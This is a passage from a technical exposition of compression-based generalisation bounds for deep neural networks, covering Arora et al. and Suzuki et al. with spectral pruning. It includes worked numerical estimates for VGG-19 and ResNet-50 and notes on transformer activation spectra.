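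Another approach keeps the least-squares estimator and local complexity but drops the layer kernels. *Minimax rates for learning spectral Barron functions by deep ReLU neural networks* (2026) assumes that f₀ belongs to a spectral Barron class, which restricts the size of its Fourier transform at high frequencies. It proves that deep ReLU networks achieve the best possible rate for this class, whereas Suzuki's deep rate has no matching lower bound. Since the condition applies directly to f₀, one can check it without finding a layered representation, but it gives no count for the individual layers.

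## Carrying a bound from a compressed network to the trained one

The theorem in the previous section requires narrow layers with widths suited to the eigenvalues, but people usually train much wider networks. However, a smaller network can often nearly reproduce the outputs of a large trained one. *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2018) uses such compressed networks to prove bounds that depend on the size of the smaller network.

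### The compression argument

Let f̂ be the trained network and ĝ the compressed one. Suppose q numbers determine ĝ, and each has k possible values. There are then kᵠ possible compressed networks, so with n training examples, Hoeffding's inequality bounds all their generalisation gaps at once by about √(q log k/(2n)). For q = 1,000, k = 256 and n = 50,000, this is 0.24.

For a classifier, suppose that no class score differs between f̂ and ĝ by more than γ/2 on the training examples. Then ĝ correctly classifies every training example on which f̂ prefers the correct class by a margin of more than γ. The paper's condition allows a difference of γ, which is too large because two scores can move in opposite directions. The training error of ĝ is therefore at most the fraction of training examples on which f̂ has a margin of γ or less, and its error rate on new data is at most that fraction plus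 0.24.

The list of possible compressed networks must not depend on the data, but the choice of ĝ from the list can. The description of ĝ can also refer to a "helper string", such as the random initial weights, without loosening the bound, as long as one fixes the string before seeing the data.

Arora and colleagues use random matrices with entries +1 and −1 as the helper string. They record the inner product of each one with the trained weight matrix, then rebuild an approximate weight matrix from these numbers. The error behaves like noise spread evenly over all directions. A trained layer typically amplifies its actual input more than such noise, so the relative error shrinks as it passes through later layers.

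They computed the resulting counts for VGG-19, a 19-layer image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. Ignoring constants, logarithms and factors of depth, the count for one layer with 2.4 million weights was about 23,000, or about 1% of them. But for an earlier layer with 590,000 weights, the count was 3.5 million. Since CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, the bound is vacuous, although it is orders of magnitude smaller than the norm-based bounds in the same comparison.

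### Agreement on the training inputs is not enough

Arora and colleagues point out that their bound applies to the compressed network ĝ, not the trained network f̂. Compression only requires the two networks to agree on the training inputs. Suppose ĝ is a small classifier with outputs +1 and −1 that is wrong on 5% of new examples. A large enough network f̂ could agree with ĝ on every training input and give the opposite answer almost everywhere else. It would compress perfectly to ĝ but be wrong on 95% of new examples.

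One remedy is to make the two networks agree at every possible input. Arora and colleagues do this in one example by removing the small singular values of each weight matrix. Bounding the resulting error then requires assuming the worst case in every later layer, so the bound contains the product of the layers' largest singular values. The random compression avoids this product, but only by relying on how the network behaves on the training inputs.

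In *Compression based bound for non-compressed network*, Suzuki, Abe and Nishimura use local Rademacher complexity to bound the generalisation gap of the trained network f̂ itself. They assume that the loss is 1-Lipschitz and that all outputs lie between −M and M, where M ≥ 1. Let F be the class of networks that training might return, and G the class of compressed networks.

### Splitting the gap

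The gap of the trained network splits into two parts:

R(f̂) − R̂(f̂) = [R(ĝ) − R̂(ĝ)] + [(R(f̂) − R(ĝ)) − (R̂(f̂) − R̂(ĝ))].

The first bracket is the gap of the compressed network. Symmetrisation and contraction bound it by 2 Rad_n(G) plus a confidence term, and G can be a small class.

The second bracket is the generalisation gap of a difference between two losses. A simple approach would bound R(f̂) − R(ĝ) and R̂(f̂) − R̂(ĝ) separately. Because the loss is 1-Lipschitz, these differences are at most ‖f̂ − ĝ‖ and ‖f̂ − ĝ‖ₙ, the L2 distances between the networks on new data and on the training inputs. If both distances are 0.1, this adds 0.2 to the bound, however many training examples there are.

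The compressed network may have a noticeably different loss from the original, but the difference is almost the same on the training data as on new data, so the two differences nearly cancel. For a fixed pair of networks f and g, the loss difference ℓ(f) − ℓ(g) has variance at most ‖f − g‖². Its average over n examples typically differs from its expected value by at most ‖f − g‖/√n, which is 0.001 when ‖f − g‖ = 0.1 and n = 10,000.

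Since f̂ and ĝ depend on the data, the argument must cover all pairs at once. Let Φ(r) be the Rademacher complexity of the loss differences ℓ(f) − ℓ(g) with f in F, g in G and ‖f − g‖ ≤ r. Talagrand's inequality bounds the second bracket by a constant times

Φ(r) + r√(t/n) + (1 + tM)/n

for every pair within distance r, with probability at least 1 − e^(−t).

### From training inputs to new inputs

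The radius r in this step is a distance on new data, whereas compression controls only the distance on the training inputs, ‖f̂ − ĝ‖ₙ ≤ r̂. The critical radius connects the two. Let φ(r) bound the local complexity of the differences f − g, again for f in F and g in G. Suzuki and colleagues define r* as the smallest radius r for which

8φ(r)/r² + 2M√(t/n)/r + 2M²t/(r²n) ≤ ½.

Apart from constants and the confidence terms, this is the usual equation φ(r) = r². Peeling then shows that, with probability at least 1 − e^(−t), every difference h = f − g satisfies

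‖h‖² ≤ 2(‖h‖ₙ² + r*²).

(The inequality concerns h², whose slope can reach 4M, so contraction should add a factor of 4M to the first term in the definition of r*. The paper omits it.)

If F contains networks like the one that reverses its answers away from the training inputs, then h is zero on the training inputs and ±2 almost everywhere else. The inequality can hold for such an h only if r*² is at least about 2. A small r* therefore rules out this kind of disagreement.

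### The theorem

Let ṙ = √(2(r̂² + r*²)). Combining the three steps, with probability at least 1 − 3e^(−t),

R(f̂) − R̂(f̂) ≤ 2 Rad_n(G) + M√(2t/n) + C[Φ(ṙ) + ṙ√(t/n) + (1 + tM)/n],

where C is an absolute constant. This version corrects three misprints. The published statement has r̂² where the proof uses r̂ as the limit on ‖f̂ − ĝ‖ₙ, and it puts M inside the square root in the confidence term. The text before it also gives ½ as the limit on ‖h‖²/(‖h‖ₙ² + r*²), which should be 2.

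Suppose r̂ = 0.1, r*² = 0.005 and n = 10,000. Then ṙ is 0.17, and at 95% confidence (t = 4.1) the term ṙ√(t/n) is 0.0035. Adding the two distances directly would have contributed 0.27 to the bound. The terms outside the square brackets bound the gap of ĝ, so they still shrink only as 1/√n.

The theorem's bound still depends on the large class F, through both Φ and r*. If F contains every network with P weights, r*² is of order P/n, up to logarithms and factors of depth and M. The theorem is then useless if the network has more weights than there are training examples. It helps only if training returns networks from a more restricted class.

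### Weight matrices close to low rank

Suzuki and colleagues first assume that the j-th largest singular value of every weight matrix W_l is at most V₀j^(−α), with α > ½. Keeping only the s largest singular values changes the matrix by at most V₀s^(−α), measured by the largest singular value of the difference. The new matrix has rank s, so it is a product of two thin matrices. For a 500-by-500 matrix and s = 10, the two thin matrices have 10,000 entries in total, compared with 250,000 in the original.

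Let R₂ be a limit on the largest singular value of each weight matrix, D a limit on the length of the inputs, and m_tot the number of input and hidden nodes. Up to constants and a term that shrinks faster, the gap is then at most

√(L · m_tot · (2LV₀R₂^(L−1)D)^(1/α) · log n/n).

The bound now depends on the number of nodes instead of the number of weights. With one output, the network from the first section has 642,500 weights and 1,784 input and hidden nodes. For n = 10,000, √(L·P/n) is 13.9 and √(L·m_tot/n) is 0.73. The logarithmic factor alone increases the second value to 2.2, so the bound is still vacuous at this sample size, even without the norm factor.

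Under the same assumption, the bound on f̂ is smaller than the bound on ĝ. The older argument compares the expected loss of ĝ with the training loss of f̂, so its bound includes the full compression error. Ignoring constants, depth and logarithms, that bound is s^(−α) + √(s·m_tot/n). With α = 1, m_tot = 1,000 and a million examples, the best balance is near s = 10, where each term is 0.1. For f̂, the compression error matters much less, so a fixed small rank is enough and the main term is √(m_tot/n), about 0.03.

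This application does not actually need the new theorem, as the paper acknowledges. Covering F at resolution ε requires ranks of order ε^(−1/α), so the logarithm of the covering number is of order m_tot·ε^(−1/α). Dudley's method integrates its square root, and the integral is finite when α > ½. It gives the order √(m_tot/n) without any compressed network. The singular-value assumption is more useful in combination with another one, because it also makes the local complexity small:

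Φ(r) ≈ r^(1−1/(2α)) √(m_tot/n) + (m_tot/n)^(2α/(2α+1)).

### Adding the layer covariance

The second assumption is that the j-th eigenvalue of each hidden layer's covariance, computed on the training inputs, is at most U₀j^(−β), with β > 1, so each layer has few effective degrees of freedom. As in the previous section, about N log N nodes are enough to approximate the layer, where N is the number of effective degrees of freedom at a threshold set by the allowed error. But the method now selects these nodes from the trained network. It reconstructs the remaining activations as linear combinations of the selected ones and absorbs that reconstruction into the next weight matrix.

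Compressing one layer changes the inputs to the next, so the measured covariance no longer describes those inputs exactly. The proof corrects for this by adding to the count a term proportional to the squared error accumulated so far divided by the squared error allowed in the current layer.

Ignoring this correction, a compression error of r needs layers of width r^(−2/β), and hence r^(−4/β) weights between two hidden layers. The complexity of G is then of order √(r^(−4/β)/n), which grows as r gets smaller. The main part of Φ(r) shrinks as r gets smaller. Setting the two equal gives r = m_tot^(−1/(4/β + 2 − 1/α)), and the gap is at most of order

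√(m_tot^θ/n) + (m_tot/n)^(2α/(2α+1)), where θ = (4/β)/(4/β + 2 − 1/α).

For 1,784 nodes and a million examples, without constants, norms, depth or logarithms, the two terms are:

| Assumptions | θ | First term | Second term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only, α = 1 | 1 | 0.042 | 0.015 |
| α = 1, β = 2 | 0.67 | 0.012 | 0.015 |
| α = 1, β = 4 | 0.50 | 0.006 | 0.015 |
| α = 2, β = 4 | 0.40 | 0.004 | 0.006 |

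The logarithms reverse this improvement at realistic sizes. The first term of the full theorem has log³ n under the square root, while the bound for weights alone has log n. With a million examples, the logarithms raise the first term from 0.012 to 0.62 in the full theorem and from 0.042 to 0.16 in the bound for weights alone. For α = 1 and β = 2, the covariance assumption lowers the first term only if the network has more than about seven million nodes.

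The correction for earlier layers also leaves a term of order M·L²·(R_F/R₂)²·√(log³ n/n), where R_F bounds the Frobenius norm of each weight matrix. With three layers, M = 1 and R_F = R₂, this expression equals 0.46 for a million examples. Suzuki and colleagues suspect that the factor L² comes from their proof technique.

### A rank-one example

The paper compares the result with norm-based bounds using a network in which every layer has width m and every weight equals 1/m. Each layer averages its inputs and sends the average to every node, so the width has no effect on what the network computes. The largest singular value of each weight matrix is 1 and all the others are zero. The assumptions therefore hold for arbitrarily large α and β, and θ is close to zero.

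The norms in the norm-based bounds grow with the width m. A bound by Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017) sums the lengths of the columns of each weight matrix. The m columns each have length 1/√m, so the sum is √m and the bound is of order √(m/n). Wei and Ma (2019) also use the sum of the absolute weights, which is m, and their bound is of order √((m + m²)/n). For m = 500 and n = 10,000, these expressions equal 0.22 and 5.0.

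The paper compares earlier bounds with only the first term of its own, which approaches 1/√n, or 0.01. The second term approaches m_tot/n, which is at least 0.05. A fairer comparison includes both terms and the factors of depth. For large α and β, the paper gives its bound as L²√(log n/n) + L·m_tot/n. With three layers and before constants, this is 0.72, compared with 1.16 for the bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky and 31 for that of Wei and Ma. The new bound is still the smallest, but by much less than when only its first term is counted. For matrices with small norms and no decay in their singular values, the order can reverse.

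### What must be fixed before seeing the data

The theorem requires F and G to be independent of the training data, so one must choose α, V₀, the norm limits and the compressed widths before seeing the data. The covariance condition, however, can be checked on the training inputs after training, because it serves only to show that some ĝ in G is close to f̂ on those inputs.

To choose the classes after training, one can prepare a list of K pairs (F, G) beforehand and apply a union bound, which replaces t by t + log K. Suzuki and colleagues mention this extension but do not work it out. With ten candidate values for each of α, V₀, β and U₀, K is 10,000 and log K is 9.2. For M = 1 and n = 10,000, the confidence term M√(2t/n) then rises from 0.029 to 0.052. Choosing all four values separately in each of 20 layers would raise it to 0.19. Rounding each measured value to one on the list also loosens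 the bound slightly.

### When the singular values decay too slowly

Any matrix satisfies the singular-value condition for every α if V₀ is large enough. The 500-by-500 identity matrix has 500 singular values equal to 1, so the condition requires V₀ = 500^α. The factor V₀^(1/α) in the bound is then 500, the width of the layer, whatever α is. Multiplying the width by the number of nodes gives roughly the number of weights, so the bound is no better than one based on the parameter count.

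Large random matrices are similar, with about half their singular values above 40% of the largest. If training makes only small changes to random initial weights, the final matrices are not close to low rank, even if the changes are. Arora and colleagues' helper string can contain the initial weights, so only the changes need compressing.

The factor R₂^(L−1) can also be large. For R₂ = 2 and 20 layers, it multiplies the bound by 724 if α = 1, and by 5 if α = 4. A refined version of the theorem replaces this factor with a limit on how strongly the trained network amplifies small disturbances between layers on the training inputs. This limit is usually much smaller, but it is another quantity to fix in advance or include in the union bound.

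*Operator-Based Generalization Bound for Deep Learning* (2025) bounds the Rademacher complexity of networks whose layers do not lose any direction of their input. It requires the product of each weight matrix's singular values to be at least some positive constant. This excludes matrices that are exactly low-rank, because the product is then zero. For a 500-by-500 matrix with singular values 1/j for j = 1 to 500, the product is about 10⁻¹¹³⁴.

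### Random compression that also works on new inputs

*Compression Implies Generalization* (Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2021) extends Arora and colleagues' bound to the original network without using a class of differences. The compression uses random choices that don't depend on the data. For any given input, including a new one, it preserves the network's output within a small relative error with probability at least 1 − 1/n. This holds if certain measures of the network's sensitivity at that input are within set limits.

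If every training example has a margin of at least γ, the error rate on new data is of order Δ, which is roughly the number of parameters in the compressed network divided by n. Arora and colleagues' bound for the compressed network is of order √Δ. The faster rate helps only if Δ is below 1. The parameter counts that Arora and colleagues list for the layers of VGG-19 add up to about 4.2 million, and dividing by 50,000 images gives a Δ of about 84.

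Grønlund and colleagues also calculate how much using measured quantities loosens the bound. A network with L layers has 2L + 1 such quantities. Rounding each up to a whole number between 1 and n leaves n^(2L+1) combinations, so the union bound adds (2L + 1)(log n)/n to Δ. For 19 layers and 50,000 examples, this adds only 0.008.

### Bounds based on the rank of the weights

Recent work on low-rank networks bounds the generalisation gap of the trained network directly. In *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025) describe a bound by Pinto, Rangamani and Poggio (2025) that grows in proportion to the rank but contains a constant raised to the power L, the number of layers. Ledent, Alves and Lei put this constant at 11 or more, so the factor is at least 1,331 for three layers.

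Their own bound avoids this factor by using a soft version of the rank. For a weight matrix with largest singular value 1, the soft rank is the sum of its singular values, each raised to a power p between 0 and 2. It equals the ordinary rank at p = 0 and the squared Frobenius norm at p = 2. The proof splits each matrix at a singular-value threshold, counting parameters for the part above it and using a norm-based covering number for the rest.

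Apart from constants, logarithms and factors of depth, a layer between widths m and m′ contributes

Π^(2p/(p+2)) · (soft rank)^(2/(p+2)) · (m + m′)^(1+p/(p+2)),

where Π is the largest input length times the product of the layers' largest singular values. This contribution plays the role of a parameter count. Suppose a 500-by-500 matrix has ten singular values of 1 and 490 of 0.01:

| p | Soft rank | Contribution if Π = 1 | Contribution if Π = 100 |
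|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| ½ | 59 | 104,000 | 660,000 |
| 1 | 15 | 61,000 | 1,300,000 |
| 2 | 10 | 100,000 | 10,000,000 |

The matrix has 250,000 weights, so the soft rank improves on that count when Π = 1 but not when Π = 100. If the small singular values were exactly zero, the contribution at p = 0 would be 10,000 for any Π.

The bound holds for all values of p at once, so one can choose the best p for each layer after training, whereas Suzuki and colleagues' theorem requires fixing α beforehand. The bound also contains a term of order √(L³/n), which is 0.4 for 20 layers and 50,000 examples. A separate argument removes this term when p = 0 in every layer.

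Ledent and colleagues state that their bounds are vacuous for large networks unless one also optimises the bound aggressively, and they leave fast rates to future work. They also note that most research on rank in trained networks finds low-rank activations, whereas their theorem needs low-rank weights. If a layer's activations on the training inputs lie in an r-dimensional subspace, a matrix of rank at most r can replace the next weight matrix without changing any training output. But the resulting compressed network may differ from the trained one on new inputs.

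## Measuring the count on a trained network and computing the bound

The compression bounds depend on counts and decay exponents that one can measure on a trained network:

1. Run the training inputs through the network and record each hidden layer's activation vector.
2. Form the layer covariance, an m_l-by-m_l matrix, without subtracting the mean.
3. Compute its eigenvalues μⱼ.
4. Set the threshold λ_l to the same fraction of the trace in every layer.
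5. Compute the count N_l(λ_l) of effective degrees of freedom.
6. Plot log μⱼ against log j. The slope over a stated range of j is an estimate of −β.
7. Convert the counts into layer widths and the widths into a number of weights, and insert this number into the bound.

Doubling every activation multiplies the trace and all the eigenvalues by four, so the count stays the same if the threshold is set relative to the trace, but would rise if λ were fixed.

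The computation is fast. For a layer of 4,096 units and 50,000 inputs, the second step takes about 8 × 10¹¹ multiplications, which a modern graphics processor can do in seconds. Thresholds near a millionth of the trace need 64-bit arithmetic, because rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic can be almost as large as the eigenvalues that matter.

A convolutional layer needs a different covariance because it applies the same small filters at every position in an image. Each filter produces one channel of output. *Spectral Pruning* (Suzuki, Abe and colleagues, 2020) computes the covariance between channels, averaging over positions as well as images. With 3-by-3 filters, a layer with m input channels and m′ output channels has 9mm′ weights.

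### Choosing which units to keep

Spectral pruning removes units from a trained network and uses the layer covariance to decide which. For a set J of units to keep, Suzuki and colleagues define two losses. The input information loss measures how badly a linear combination of the kept activations reconstructs the whole layer:

min over A of (1/n) Σᵢ ‖φ(xᵢ) − Aφ_J(xᵢ)‖² + a ridge penalty on A,

where φ(x) is the layer's activation vector and φ_J(x) contains only the kept units. This is ridge regression, so the best A depends only on the layer covariance and the penalty. The output information loss applies the same idea to the quantities that the next layer computes from φ. The method minimises θ times the input loss plus 1 − θ times the output loss, for some θ between 0 and 1.

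Suppose a layer has three units, each with mean square 1. The first two are exact copies, and the third is uncorrelated with them. If we ignore the penalty, keeping the first and third units reconstructs the layer perfectly, while keeping the two copies loses the third unit completely. Ranking units by the size of their activations wouldn't distinguish these choices. If the next layer gives the third unit zero weight, we can drop that unit too under the output loss.

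Finding the best set is computationally hard, so the method chooses units greedily. It starts with none and repeatedly adds the one that reduces the combined loss most. It then absorbs the reconstruction A into the next weight matrix, as in the previous section, without further training.

The theory also uses leverage scores, which add up to 1 and give each unit's share of the count. The score of unit j is the j-th diagonal entry of T(T + λI)⁻¹ divided by N(λ), where T is the layer covariance. In the three-unit example with λ = 0.1, the scores are 0.26 for each copy and 0.49 for the third unit. The theorem makes the ridge penalty on each unit proportional to its score. It also limits the sum of 1/score over the kept units to at most 5/3 times the layer's width times the number of units kept, which excludes sets with many units that contribute almost nothing.

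### The bound for the pruned network

Let m′_l be the number of units kept in hidden layer l, and let λ_l be the smallest threshold for which

m′_l ≥ 5 N_l(λ_l) log(80 N_l(λ_l)).

Keeping more units permits a lower threshold. *Spectral Pruning for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021) uses the same count for networks that process sequences, with 16N/δ inside the logarithm. Setting δ = 1/5 gives the factor of 80 used here.

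Assume that the activation is scale invariant and 1-Lipschitz, as ReLU is, and that every row of W_l has length at most R/√m_l. If one prunes from the last hidden layer backwards with θ = 1, the pruned network ĝ satisfies

‖f̂ − ĝ‖ₙ ≤ δ₁, where δ₁ = Σ_{l=1}^{L−1} R̄^(L−l) √λ_l

and R̄ is a constant multiple of R. For other values of θ, each term has an extra factor that depends on the weights and the counts.

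The second theorem bounds the expected loss of ĝ. If the loss is ρ-Lipschitz and we clip the networks' outputs to lie between −M and M, then with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−t),

R(ĝ) ≤ R̂(f̂) + ρ[δ₁ + CM(δ₂ + δ₂² + √((t + Σ_l log m_l)/n))],

where C is an unspecified constant, the last sum is over hidden layers, and

δ₂² = (1/n) Σ_l m′_l m′_{l+1} · (a logarithm of the norms and depth).

Pruning more units increases δ₁, the compression error, and reduces δ₂, the error from having a finite sample. The bound holds for all choices of widths at once, so we can choose the widths after looking at the trained network. For the hidden layers of VGG-19, the image classifier from the previous section, Σ log m_l is 107. With n = 50,000 and 95% confidence, the last square root is only 0.047.

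This bound applies to ĝ, not to the trained network f̂. The theorem for f̂ in the previous section needs further assumptions.

### What the pruning experiments found

Suzuki and colleagues first tested whether faster eigenvalue decay makes a layer easier to compress. They trained networks with hidden layers of 300, 1,000 and 300 units on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In the third hidden layer, the eigenvalues, measured relative to the largest, fell much faster for MNIST than for CIFAR-10. When they pruned this layer alone, the relative compression error was about 100 times smaller for MNIST at the same width. The result supports the link between eigenvalues and compression, but the experiment compares only two data sets and doesn't test the generalisation bound.

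They then varied λ and θ while pruning VGG-13, a 13-layer relative of VGG-19, on CIFAR-10. The best λ fell as they kept more parameters, which agrees with the width condition. The best θ was about 0.3 at every size, so combining the two losses worked better than using either alone. At the larger sizes, neither setting had much effect.

The largest experiments used ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, on the ImageNet photographs. Fine-tuning here means ten more passes over the training data after pruning. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the network's highest-scoring category is correct.

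| Network | Parameters | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First ResNet-50, original | 25.56 million | 72.89% |
| Pruned and fine-tuned | 12.38 million | 72.99% |
| Second ResNet-50, original | 25.56 million | 75.21% |
| Pruned, not fine-tuned | 20.69 million | 66.12% |
| Pruned and fine-tuned | 20.69 million | 74.04% |

The earlier pruning method ThiNet had reached 71.01% accuracy with 12.38 million parameters. Spectral pruning is therefore a competitive practical method, although the scores for the other methods come from their own papers. Removing a fifth of the second network's parameters lowered its accuracy by nine percentage points, and fine-tuning recovered about eight of them.

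### Counts for a 19-layer network

Suzuki and colleagues also computed counts for VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10, with λ equal to a thousandth of the trace. Their parameter count for a layer is 9 times the product of the N values on either side. The first four columns below come from their paper, which takes the third from Arora and colleagues. The other columns are calculated from these. N is the square root of one-ninth of the parameter count, which assumes that the N values on either side are equal, and the required width is 5N log(80N).

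| Layer | Weights | Arora and colleagues' count | Count from N | N | Required width | Actual width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,728 | 1,645 | 1,013 | – | – | 3 and 64 |
| 4 | 147,456 | 644,654 | 84,499 | 97 | 4,300 | 128 |
| 6 | 589,824 | 3,457,882 | 270,216 | 173 | 8,200 | 256 |
| 9 | 1,179,648 | 36,920 | 50,768 | 75 | 3,300 | 256 and 512 |
| 12 | 2,359,296 | 22,735 | 4,583 | 23 | 860 | 512 |
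| 15 | 2,359,296 | 26,584 | 3,886 | 21 | 780 | 512 |

The counts based on N are smaller in every layer except the ninth. The count is 0.16% of the number of weights in layer 15 but 57% in layer 4. With this threshold, 128 equal eigenvalues would give an N of 113, so layer 4's N of 97 is close to the maximum.

Suzuki, Abe and Nishimura measured the same architecture in the appendix to their paper on uncompressed networks, counting the eigenvalues above a given fraction of the largest one. If μⱼ is proportional to j^(−β), lowering the threshold tenfold multiplies this count by 10^(1/β), so the published counts give a rough estimate of β. The last column below shows the estimate from the first two thresholds.

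| Input to layer | Width | Above 10⁻¹ | Above 10⁻² | Above 10⁻³ | Estimated β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 128 | 9 | 76 | 128 | 1.1 |
| 7 | 256 | 17 | 219 | 256 | 0.9 |
| 11 | 512 | 3 | 15 | 41 | 1.4 |
| 15 | 512 | 3 | 7 | 18 | 2.7 |
| 18 | 4,096 | 7 | 10 | 11 | 6.5 |

The eigenvalues decay quickly near the output. The input to layer 18 has 4,096 units but only 11 eigenvalues above a thousandth of the largest, close to the ten classes in CIFAR-10. In the early and middle layers, the estimates of β are close to 1, whereas the theory assumes that β exceeds 1. As with the singular values of the weights, any finite list of eigenvalues satisfies the assumption if the constant is large enough, but a larger constant loosens the bound.

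The appendix also compares compression through the covariance with compression through the weights alone. At the 10⁻¹ threshold, the covariance method leaves about 8,900 parameters in the whole network. The weights-only method leaves about 1.5 million, a figure recomputed from the published ranks because the published parameter counts are misaligned with them by two layers. Using the covariance removes more parameters because narrowing the layers removes both rows and columns, so the parameter count shrinks with the square of the width, whereas lowering the rank of a weight matrix reduces the count only in proportion to the rank.

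### Putting the counts into the bound

Neither paper evaluates its bound numerically for VGG-19, but the published counts are enough to estimate the main term. The counts for the six layers in the first table total 414,965. Dividing by 50,000 training images and taking the square root gives 2.9. The bound is already vacuous, even though this estimate leaves out 13 layers and all constants. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take about 41 million images. The VGG-19 that Arora and colleagues trained had no training errors and an error rate of 7.55% on validation images, a gap of about 0.08.

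Including the omitted factors makes the bound worse. Even with the favourable values R̄ = M = 1, inputs of length at most 1 and no large biases, the logarithm in δ₂² is about 5, which raises δ₂ from 2.9 to 6.5. The theorem also adds a δ₂² term, which is then about 42. The paper's simplified version leaves this term out, which is reasonable only when δ₂ is below 1.

The count of 414,965 is also based on only N units per layer, whereas the theorem requires 5N log(80N). In the five layers where we can estimate N, the required width exceeds the actual width. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for a network pruned to N units per layer at this threshold. The width requirement allows a 512-channel layer to be pruned only if N is at most 14.

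The appendix's counts cover all 19 layers, so the same calculation is possible for the whole network:

| Threshold relative to the largest eigenvalue | Total count | √(count/n) |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹ | 8,939 | 0.42 |
| 10⁻² | 968,690 | 4.4 |
| 10⁻³ | 2,158,512 | 6.6 |
| No compression | 38,934,208 | 28 |

The first row's 0.42 is non-vacuous only because we again set each width equal to the count. If we instead use 5N log(80N) units per layer, with the appendix's count as N, the total rises from 8,939 to about 3.4 million and 0.42 becomes 8.2. This leaves a layer unpruned when the formula exceeds its width.

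A threshold of 10⁻¹ also allows a large compression error. In the theorem behind these counts, it corresponds to a squared error of 0.4 times the largest eigenvalue in each layer, before later layers amplify that error.

Setting λ to a thousandth of the trace, which Suzuki and colleagues call sufficiently small, still permits a sizeable error. For a weight vector w, their theorem bounds the squared error in w·φ(x) by 4λ wᵀT(T + λI)⁻¹w. Averaged over random directions of w, this bound is 4λN/tr(T) times the mean square of w·φ(x). In layer 15 that factor is 4 × 0.001 × 21, or 0.084, so the typical error can be up to 29% of the output. In layer 4 the limit is 62%. Trained weights don't point in random directions, so the actual errors may be smaller, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

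δ₁ contains powers of R̄. The paper assumes that R is about 1, but a 500-by-500 rotation has R = √500, about 22. Even if R̄ were 2, the error from the first hidden layer of a 19-layer network would be multiplied by 2¹⁸, about 262,000, in δ₁.

### Common errors

Counts from different layers or models are comparable only if they use the same threshold. Depending on the threshold, the published count for layer 15 of VGG-19 is 108, 882, 3,886 or 4,536. A thousandth of the trace is a higher threshold than a thousandth of the largest eigenvalue, because the trace is the sum of all the eigenvalues. Suzuki and colleagues used a thousandth of the trace for their table but a millionth for pruning ResNet-50, so the table doesn't describe the widths they needed in practice. It is safer to report the count at several thresholds and to choose the threshold for the bound based on the sum of the compression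 and sampling errors.

Subtracting the mean can also change the count. Suppose a layer has 100 units whose activations are independent, each with mean 1 and variance 1. The uncentred covariance has one eigenvalue of 101 and 99 eigenvalues of 1. At λ = 1, the count is 50.5 without centring and 50 with it. But centring also reduces the trace from 200 to 100, so if λ is set to one hundredth of the trace, the count is 34 without centring and 50 with it. The theorems use the uncentred covariance.

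Too few inputs make the count too low. Convolutional layers can hide this problem. Fifty images with 1,024 positions each provide 51,200 activation vectors, but vectors from the same image are strongly related. Sample size should therefore be checked by doubling the number of images rather than the number of positions.

The most serious mistake is to treat successful pruning as proof that a network generalises well. The pruned ResNet-50 has 12.38 million parameters and ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images, so √(parameters/n) is 3.1 before any constants. Fine-tuning also changes the weights after pruning, so the compression error δ₁ no longer applies to the final network. The final network's 72.99% accuracy was measured on separate images, and the bound adds nothing to that evidence.

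### Measurements on transformers

Recent work has measured activation eigenvalues in transformers, the networks behind large language models, but mainly to study training and efficiency. In *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, Jha and Reagen (2025) trained LLaMA-style models with 70, 130 and 250 million parameters. The feed-forward layers in these models process each token (a word or part of a word) separately. Jha and Reagen varied the width of these layers from one to eight times the width of the vector representing each token.

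Jha and Reagen computed two effective ranks from the centred covariance. The first is the participation ratio. The second is the exponential of the eigenvalues' entropy after dividing them by their sum, and it gives more weight to small eigenvalues. In the 130-million-parameter model, doubling the width multiplied the entropy-based rank by about 2.1 but the participation ratio by only 1.5. The other two models showed the same difference, although the fits for the participation ratio were poor. Jha and Reagen conclude that widening mostly adds directions with little variance. They did not compute N(λ), but their results suggest that it would grow slowly with width at a high threshold λ and nearly in proportion to width at a low one.

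*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports decay exponents of about 1.2 to 1.3 for transformer activations. If the layers of the true function f₀ had these exponents, Suzuki's rate for deep networks would be between n^(−0.38) and n^(−0.39), which is slower than 1/√n.

A single exponent may also be a poor summary of the spectrum, because the estimate can depend on which part is fitted. In the VGG-19 counts, the estimate for the input to layer 11 is 1.4 from the first two thresholds and 2.3 from the last two. *Spectral Lens* (2026) fits the exponent within a window of ranks and moves the window to higher ranks for larger models, so its exponents for models of different sizes can describe different parts of the spectrum.

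The spectral pruning bound doesn't apply directly to these measurements. It assumes a scale-invariant, 1-Lipschitz activation, and LLaMA's feed-forward layers violate this assumption because they multiply two functions of the input. The bound also requires independent examples, but tokens from the same document depend on one another, so using the number of tokens as n would make the bound look much tighter than the theory justifies.

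## Reading how the bound changes with depth, width and sample size

The estimated bounds for VGG-19 were above 1 even with constants omitted. To see why, we can factor a bound into powers of the sample size n, the depth L and the width; a product of weight norms over the layers; and the constants and logarithms that most papers leave out.

The power of n determines how much extra data would offset an increase in the bound's other factors. Offsetting a tenfold increase takes 10 times as many examples if the bound shrinks as 1/n, 100 times as many if it shrinks as 1/√n, and 10,000 times as many if it shrinks as n^(−1/4). A faster rate doesn't guarantee a smaller bound, since C₁/n is below C₂/√n only when n exceeds (C₁/C₂)². Similarly, the rates for different decay exponents in Suzuki's theorem aren't enough to tell which bound is smaller, because they leave out factors that grow with depth.

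### The bounds in one notation

Suppose every layer has width m and every weight matrix satisfies the same limits. R₂ limits the largest singular value, R_F the Frobenius norm, R_row the sum of the row lengths, and R_abs the sum of the absolute weights. Inputs have length at most 1, and classifiers have a margin of 1.

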